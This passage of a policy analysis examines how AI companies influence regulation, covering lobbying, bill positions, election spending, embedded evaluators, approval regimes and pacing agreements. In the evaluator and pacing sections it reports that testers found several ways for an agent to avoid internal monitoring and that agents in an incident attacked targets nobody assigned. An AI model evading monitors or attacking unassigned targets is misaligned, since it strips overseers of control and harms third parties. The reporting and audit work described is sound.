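Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

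Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in 9. The status of industry figures and influence through the media each came up in 7. These counts reflect what the experts had noticed and don't measure how much each channel changes policy.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought AI developers had little reason to try because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars each quarter. Another said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and the low cost of complying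 with current laws supports that view.

**Setting the agenda.** A company can influence a law before anyone drafts it, by shaping which problems officials think they have to solve. The experts said companies present safety and innovation as opposites, or warn policymakers that regulation would let China win an AI race. A former congressional staffer complained that companies like to argue over technical details, which they know far better than anyone in the legislature.

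Companies also write the standards that governments later adopt. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that under such voluntary commitments the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such policies. The state can penalize a company that breaks its commitments, which is an improvement, but the company still decides what to commit to.

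In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use the language of safety to resist oversight. In their account, companies present AI testing as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support detailed law. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, Anthropic cited the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI similarly told the US government in 2023 that the science of measuring AI risk was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature.

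Both companies may have been right. A law that specified the tests used in 2024 would have missed much of what models could do two years later, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety methods are useless. Their argument is strongest against a company that keeps calling the science immature for as long as it faces the threat of regulation. It is less convincing against Anthropic, which has since asked for mandatory testing.

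Open release can serve the same purpose. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, and the final law contains an exemption. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Yew and Judge add that the meaning of "open source" is vague enough for a company to claim the exemption while disclosing little about how it made its model.

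**Supplying expertise.** Legislators need technical advice, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. These companies can withhold information or publicize only flattering examples. Several experts said companies do withhold information about training data. Companies also fund academic laboratories and provide the computing power that university researchers need. This influences research even if no academic changes an opinion for money, because companies can support academics who already agree with them.

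Businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities, civil society groups or government bodies in 2,664 public comments to US agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to test part of the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten.

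Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, counting the legal sources cited in comments does not measure persuasion, and companies that can meet officials in person may have less need to cite sources. Companies also speak through trade associations, whose comments cited more than three times as many legal sources as those of individual businesses. Earlier research, which Tran and colleagues review, found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do.

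Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, and the total number of AI lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. AI companies and their associations accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023. These figures measure companies' access to officials but not what the companies asked for. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

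Companies that hire former officials gain their contacts as well as their knowledge. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act. Another recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Some experts thought such moves were not yet a serious problem in 2024, but others expected them to become more common once there were rules to interpret.

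Other organisations use these channels too, as the Senate adviser on an Open Philanthropy fellowship shows. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) focuses on companies. According to the University of Edinburgh’s *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team searched news coverage of large international AI events for methods that the tobacco, drug and oil industries have used, and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. News coverage is useful for finding attempts at influence, but it rarely proves that an attempt changed a law.

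### What each company asked for

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence than their general statements about regulation. The table summarizes their public letters, statements and reported lobbying. A dash means the company took no prominent public position of its own.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
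|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Opposed it as a threat to open models | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead | Endorsed it before it passed | — | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Said it could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies |
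| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Supported it after the governor signed | Criticized an early version, then supported the signed law | — | Opposed it through the AI Alliance | Opposed it and helped fund a campaign against its sponsor |
| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Asked for federal relief from state rules | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked for a federal law to replace state rules on frontier AI | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban | Supported a federal override |
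| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text), compared with earlier requests | Included the override it wanted | Included outside audits like those it had proposed | Included the override it wanted | Included the override it wanted | Included the override it wanted, but also duties on developers |

The last row compares the bill with what the companies had already requested; it does not show how they responded to the bill. The revised bill gives OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz less of what they wanted because it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

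Some of this record supports Sacks. Anthropic endorsed a law that it said formalized what responsible laboratories already did. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this strategy in 2024, saying that a large company gets its existing practices written into law, avoids new expense and forces competitors to match it. Anthropic also says it proposed an early version of the law's revenue threshold, so it helped decide which competitors would have the heaviest duties.

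But those duties fall mainly on companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, which can easily afford them. A $500 million threshold would do little to help a company shut out start-ups. Anthropic also asked California to soften SB 1047, including by dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the state's power to act before harm had occurred. These requests count against the theory that Anthropic wants the heaviest rules possible, although they fit the simpler theory that a company prefers rules it finds acceptable.

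The record shows that companies have influenced policy and acted in their own interest, but regulatory capture also requires a policy that harms the public. The best evidence of capture would be a provision that hurts competitors without protecting anyone. SB 53's publication and reporting duties plausibly protect people, and they cost a large developer little. A future law with the same supporters could still hurt competitors without protecting anyone, so critics have good reason to examine each new threshold and exemption.

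The other companies' requests served their interests too. OpenAI's suggestion for SB 53 would have let it avoid a separate set of state duties. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that would pay less if states regulated only the uses of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought even SB 1047's narrow requirements after companies had persuaded government to follow their lead on safety. Every position in the table serves the interests of whoever holds it, so self-interest alone is not enough to discredit any of them.

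### Capture through weak rules

A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have freed developers from state duties without putting federal ones in their place. It failed in 2025 after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). Had the ban passed after heavy lobbying, it could have met both parts of Wei and colleagues' definition. Supporters would have replied that a single national market serves the public better than 50 sets of rules, so the dispute would again have been about what the public interest requires.

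New York's RAISE Act became law in a weaker form than the legislature had first passed. The June 2025 version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, already a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and by the time she signed the law that December, lawmakers had agreed to lower the maximum to $1 million and bring its duties closer to California's. Lobbying may have caused the changes, but a governor might also want two large states to have similar rules.

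Trump administration officials urged Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety and transparency bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This would count as regulatory capture if the officials acted because companies asked them to, but they may have acted because they dislike regulation anyway.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the risk of capture is a reason to write fewer laws about particular technologies. He expects organized companies to shape such laws, and he thinks legislators cannot predict a fast-moving technology well enough to regulate it in detail. He would rely instead on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which courts already apply to everyone. This approach would give companies fewer special rules to influence. But it would also suit an incumbent that wants no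 rules at all, and courts can seldom act before someone is hurt.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also spend money to influence who gets elected. The largest AI campaign group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave as an individual. It favors a single set of light national rules over state rules and said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026.

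That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Those early commitments put the side that wants lighter rules ahead by roughly nine to one, although both sides could raise more before November, and Public First Action had other donors. The imbalance fits better with what most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared in 2024, that companies would use their influence to keep rules weak, than with the idea that the whole industry is spending money to get strict regulation.

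Anthropic's donation still deserves the same suspicion as the others. A legislator who owes a seat to the company's money may hesitate to vote for a safety law the company dislikes. Campaign spending can also influence lawmakers without changing any election result, because a lawmaker who sees $10 million spent on ads against a colleague may decide to sponsor a different bill.

### Evaluators inside the companies

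Independent evaluators are supposed to give the public more reliable evidence than a company's own claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and reviews companies' safety claims. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

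In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

These arrangements are less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot make the examiner leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it takes no money.

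Critics also point to money and personal ties. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's new assessors is partly owned by OpenAI's main competitor. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. Yew and Judge note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants for independent research on how to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The field is so small that almost everyone qualified to examine a frontier model has worked with, been funded by or hoped to join one of the companies.

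In response to concerns about its funding, METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donations fund it, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its published work is stronger evidence of its independence. In October 2026 METR reported that its researchers and others from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. In November METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was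 speeding up the company's research.

Neither finding helped the company that hosted the assessment. But METR's November assessment of Anthropic also shows how much a company can withhold under a rule that permits only narrow redactions. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a sensible precaution, since the evidence concerned how to speed up AI research. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of material they cannot see, and the company with the most at stake decided what to remove.

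Government evaluators have a similar problem. Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but it often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property, according to reporting that Yew and Judge cite. A public body does not depend on a company's donations, but it may still depend on the company for early access to its models. A legal right to enter and inspect would remove that dependence for both public and private evaluators.

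### Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require yearly outside audits for large developers and continuing assessment by licensed organizations for the very largest. Licensing would give the government some control over who assesses these developers without requiring it to hire hundreds of AI specialists.

Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe a fuller version in *Regulatory Markets*. Elected governments would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate. To get a license, private regulators would have to show that their methods can achieve those results, and the government would audit them afterward. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to check AI systems, while the public keeps control of the goals.

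Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, first released the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed. Because Clark later co-founded Anthropic, a critic could nonetheless see the proposal as a leading company designing its own supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that meets a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Companies would have a strong reason to join, but victims of fraud or hacking could not sue the developer and would have to rely on the certifier's assurance that it had been careful.

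Both versions let the regulated company choose its regulator, and it may choose a lenient one. Yew and Judge point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate them highly. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators, and Ball also includes safeguards against regulators lowering their standards to attract companies. Either protection requires officials who can recognize a bad assessment, but private regulators were attractive in the first place because few officials have that expertise.

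An experiment in India suggests that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants in this group cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but AI auditors hired and paid by the companies they audit have the same reason to please their clients.

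Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Assigning the auditors centrally, as in Gujarat, would weaken a developer's influence over them. This would work less well if only a few organizations were qualified, because the auditor Illinois assigned to Anthropic or OpenAI might already have spent years working inside the company by invitation.

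## Government approval of models and agreements to slow down

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous but usually cannot stop the developer from releasing it. Several proposals in Washington would let the government block a release, and since September 2026 the heads of the leading companies have talked about slowing down together. Either measure might prevent a disaster, while fines and lawsuits could only punish those responsible afterward. But requiring approval would let officials control which models the public may use, and an agreed slowdown would let companies control how fast their own industry moves.

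### How an approval would work

Pre-deployment approval is a power of government to test a model before release and to block it. When Amodei called for it in June 2026, he took as his example the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The plan from Anthropic implies four steps:

1. The developer submits any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
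2. A government agency, or a private tester that the government authorizes, examines the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
3. Officials read the assessment and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they can block the release or reverse one that has already happened.
4. A developer that disagrees can appeal.

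Anthropic wants protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. American courts already offer some, because they can overturn an agency's decision if the agency gave no adequate reason or exceeded its statutory authority. But such a case can last a year, and the model may be out of date by then. An appeal would help a developer only if the reviewer had to decide within weeks.

The simplest way approval could favor incumbents is through queues. Suppose testers can examine 20 models a year and developers submit 25. After two years, ten models are waiting, and a new submission takes six months to reach the front. As with a shortage of auditors, the wait would hurt a newcomer more than an incumbent that can keep selling older models. Amodei describes a similar problem in medicine, where a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline.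 He expects a wave of drugs developed with AI to overload it.

Officials' discretion can also help companies they already know. Even after a test shows that a model completes six of ten simulated attacks, an official has to decide whether six is too many. An official who approves a model that later helps an attacker will have to explain that to Congress, whereas few people will ever hear about a harmless model that was never released. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse when in doubt, and they may doubt an unfamiliar company more. By June 2026, most of the leading developers had already agreed to share their models voluntarily with the federal government for review. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* quotes a description of Meta as the only major American developer without such an agreement.

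Approval also restrains incumbents, because the companies at the frontier are usually the first to build a model with a dangerous new ability. In his August post, Amodei said that the testing Anthropic had recommended to the government would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Delay is expensive for large companies too. If Anthropic earns $68 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of waiting costs it about $570 million, more than 50 times the $10 million annual compliance cost assumed earlier. A newcomer whose first product is as capable as the leaders' best may have the most to fear from approval.

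### The proposals compared

Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much permission a developer needs beforehand.

| Proposal | Who would test or inspect | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June plan | A government agency or authorized private testers | Block or reverse a release over four named dangers |
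| Amodei's November principles | Public agencies or licensed outsiders, with evaluators inside the companies | Block training as well as release, and impose waiting periods |
| Hassabis's body | An industry body modeled on FINRA | Depends on the powers Congress gives the body and its supervisor |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The new Commerce regulator | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
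| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The new Commerce regulator, with outside auditors in the July text | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act start from opposite defaults. If developers need approval for each release, an overworked office delays everyone, including companies with harmless models. If they may release unless officials object, the same office may let a dangerous model through. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes supporters of the July FRONTIER Act who praised its authority to respond to emergencies. Without such a power, an audit may achieve little. Commenting on the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, Bullock (2026) noted in *Congress Should Do Something* that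 it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and pay fees, and FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals, which can then go to a federal court. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a similar body for AI. Such a body could pay salaries that attract experts and would start with a tested appeal process. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while a body for frontier developers might have five or six. With so few members, each would know which competitor a proposed rule would hurt, and the largest could have great influence over a regulator that depended on its fees.

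The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating the speed of AI development, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028.

### The "DMV for AI" and the old airline board

Sacks called Amodei's idea a "DMV for AI," mainly because he objected to delay while China accepted none. A deadline could address part of that objection. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. A similar rule for AI would keep officials from blocking a model simply by not responding, though testers who ran out of time might ask for more information just to postpone the deadline.

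Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold back China, such as chip export controls, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the lead is even larger. Sacks's comparison also leaves out that the DMV's driving test is much the same for everyone and that an examiner who dislikes a driver's politics has little room to act on it.

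Critics of approval often cite American airline regulation before 1978, and the history supports them on competition. Anyone who wanted to start an airline had to show the Civil Aeronautics Board that "public convenience and necessity" called for its flights, and existing airlines could argue against this at the hearing. A Senate inquiry in 1975 found that the board had received 79 applications to enter the industry since 1950 and granted none. The board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state, and *Is Regulation Necessary?* (Levine, 1965) found that such airlines in California charged about half as much as regulated carriers did over similar distances.

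However, the board's protection did not make the airlines especially rich. Borenstein and Rose (2007), in *How Airline Markets Work ... or Do They?*, explain that because airlines could not cut fares, they competed by adding flights and comforts. By the early 1970s about half their seats were empty. The public lost more than the incumbents gained. Morrison and Winston (1986), in *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation*, estimated that travelers gained about $6 billion a year, in 1977 dollars, once airlines could choose their own routes and fares.

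But the board regulated business, while the FAA regulated safety. Congress abolished the board and kept the FAA, and flying kept getting safer. The precedent is therefore a strong argument against letting AI officials ask whether the market needs another model, or letting incumbents object to a newcomer's application, but a weaker one against a safety test. The FAA's worst recent failure came from too little independence. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Few companies build large airliners, but that would probably be true even without certification, because designing one costs billions of dollars.

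### Three weeks without Fable 5

The government blocked a frontier model before Congress began to debate these bills. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary reviews of new models. On June 12, days after Amodei asked for binding rules in his essay, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. As Bullock explains, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's citizenship.

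Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended a second model, Mythos 5. Both models returned on July 1, after a suspension that Parekh (2026) counts as 20 days in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials thought its abilities were similar to those that had prompted the order against Anthropic.

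In this case, regulators stopped a leading company that had been asking for regulation from selling its best products. That does not fit the simplest theory of regulatory capture, in which regulators protect the leading companies. One could argue that a competitor arranged it, but OpenAI, the obvious beneficiary, soon faced restrictions of its own.

Reason instead suspects a vendetta. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after disputes over defense contracts, which barred defense contractors from using its products. Bullock does not judge whether the order was wise, since that depends on how serious the underlying vulnerability was. He objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on legally questionable powers designed for other purposes, and gave Anthropic no due process. A published standard and written reasons would have let outsiders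 tell whether the order was a justified emergency measure or a political punishment.

Anthropic survived the episode easily. A start-up with one model and two months of cash might have closed, and any small company that had built its product on Fable 5 had to find a replacement immediately. So arbitrary power can hurt an incumbent but do more lasting damage to smaller companies.

Bullock concludes that Congress should replace such improvisation with a proper law, while Reason expects any regulation that follows to favor today's leading companies. Bullock's argument is stronger if the new law also limits the government's existing powers. Otherwise, officials who disliked the delays or the fairness of the approval process could use export controls again.

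### The call to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time, but he argued that even an extra year or two would now be useful.

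His plan has three parts. First, each frontier developer would bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to its employees', which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the companies might agree to limit the computing power they use in training, the structure of their training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to meet agreed safety standards before its developer went further.

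Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in the legal publication *Law360*. The US and Chinese governments, which matter most, were less receptive. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

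Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. In the post, which Townhall reproduces, he says they don't need anyone's permission or a suspension of antitrust law. He also says slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer models that behave predictably. He thought it would look like blackmail if the companies made their favorite regulations a condition of slowing down.

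Later events support part of this. Without a law requiring it, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic later put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. But these delays were short, and both companies continued to release frontier models, according to ot.gr (2026), a Greek news site. A company that slows down alone also cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same. Sacks himself wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it," but an agreement between competitors raises legal problems.

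In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

If Anthropic alone holds back a better model, its customers can move to OpenAI, and the threat of losing them keeps Anthropic working. If both companies hold back, customers have no better model to switch to. A pacing agreement therefore lets the companies be cautious without losing customers to each other, but it also lets them profit while doing less work, as a cartel does.

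Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But some kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, and a promise not to develop or release a product looks very much like one.

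The public interest may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in a case about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. But to test this, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

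The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Felstead's example is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute. Separate contracts with the same auditor give the companies a better defense than a contract with each other, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact is riskiest because the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

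Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing companies hold certain safety discussions. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver could strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Existing antitrust exceptions do not adequately protect pacing agreements. Holland & Knight finds that the law on joint research offers only partial protection, although a court would view companies more favorably if they jointly paid for safety research while each kept its own release schedule.

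Within a week, on September 18, four consumers filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and don't claim that the safety fears are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They still have to prove an agreement, because several companies can reach the same conclusion separately after the same frightening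 incident.

A binding law would avoid most of this, Felstead explains, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei says regulation would be the most effective way to pace the industry because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The magazine says the result would still be a cartel. Whether it would work like one depends largely on which companies the limits cover.

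### What happens to the leaders' lead

A slowdown changes the distance between companies as follows:

new lead = old lead − leaders' delay + followers' delay

Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and a slowdown sets them back two to three months. Their lead falls to one or two months if their followers lose no progress, but stays at four if the followers are set back by the same amount.

Limits that cover everyone would thus preserve the incumbents' position, which gives critics reason to be suspicious. But they would also protect the public better, since a dangerous ability would arrive two to three months later whoever developed it. Limits on the leaders alone would help challengers but delay dangerous abilities less. In August Amodei said Anthropic wanted the second kind, which would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. If he means it, critics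 are wrong that pacing would protect Anthropic's lead over domestic competitors, at least until those competitors reach the limit themselves.

Followers may slow down somewhat even if no rule covers them, because they learn from the leaders' products and publications. If a three-month delay for the leaders slows followers by half as much, the lead shrinks from four months to two and a half. American law can do little to bind Chinese developers directly, so Amodei would keep the chip controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. In November he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

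### A waiting period instead of a stop

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead and the public would lose the benefits of AI. Instead, one of his five principles is a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and regulators could extend the wait.

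During the wait, the company could still sell the new model, and its researchers could continue working with the old one. The loss is therefore only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old, a wait of *T* days costs

time lost = *T* × (1 − 1/*g*)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets the company back by 20 to 30 days. A full stop of the same length would set it back by the full 60 to 90 days, and the company would also lose sales if the stop kept the model off the market. If the new model would speed up research by only 10%, the wait sets the company back by five to eight days. If it would triple the speed, the setback is 40 to 60 days. So the waiting period slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks people are most likely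 to lose track of what is happening.

The delays would still add up if the rule covered only the leaders. At 30 days per generation of models, a four-month lead would disappear after four generations, although followers who caught up would then have to wait too.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter period of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under the same assumption of a 1.5-fold gain, this sets the company back by less than five days. The six-week delay to its next model's training is a larger sacrifice. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

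Enforcing a waiting period would be hard. An engineer who spends even five minutes using the new model to fix a bug in training software is helping to build its successor. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could notice, so the rule depends on the embedded evaluators, whose independence is disputed. Mowshowitz strongly supports risk reports and outside tests but doubts that they would have "teeth," since a company can satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He cites the example of Anthropic, which wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

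### Limits based on a measure of intelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These would apply even to AI that does exactly what its developers intend, because people might be unable to control something they cannot understand. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each one, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do.

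Altman and Brockman would rely on standards shared among developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan gives governments no specific role and leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it. Such an agreement would also face the antitrust problem directly, because competitors would be promising each other to hold back their products.

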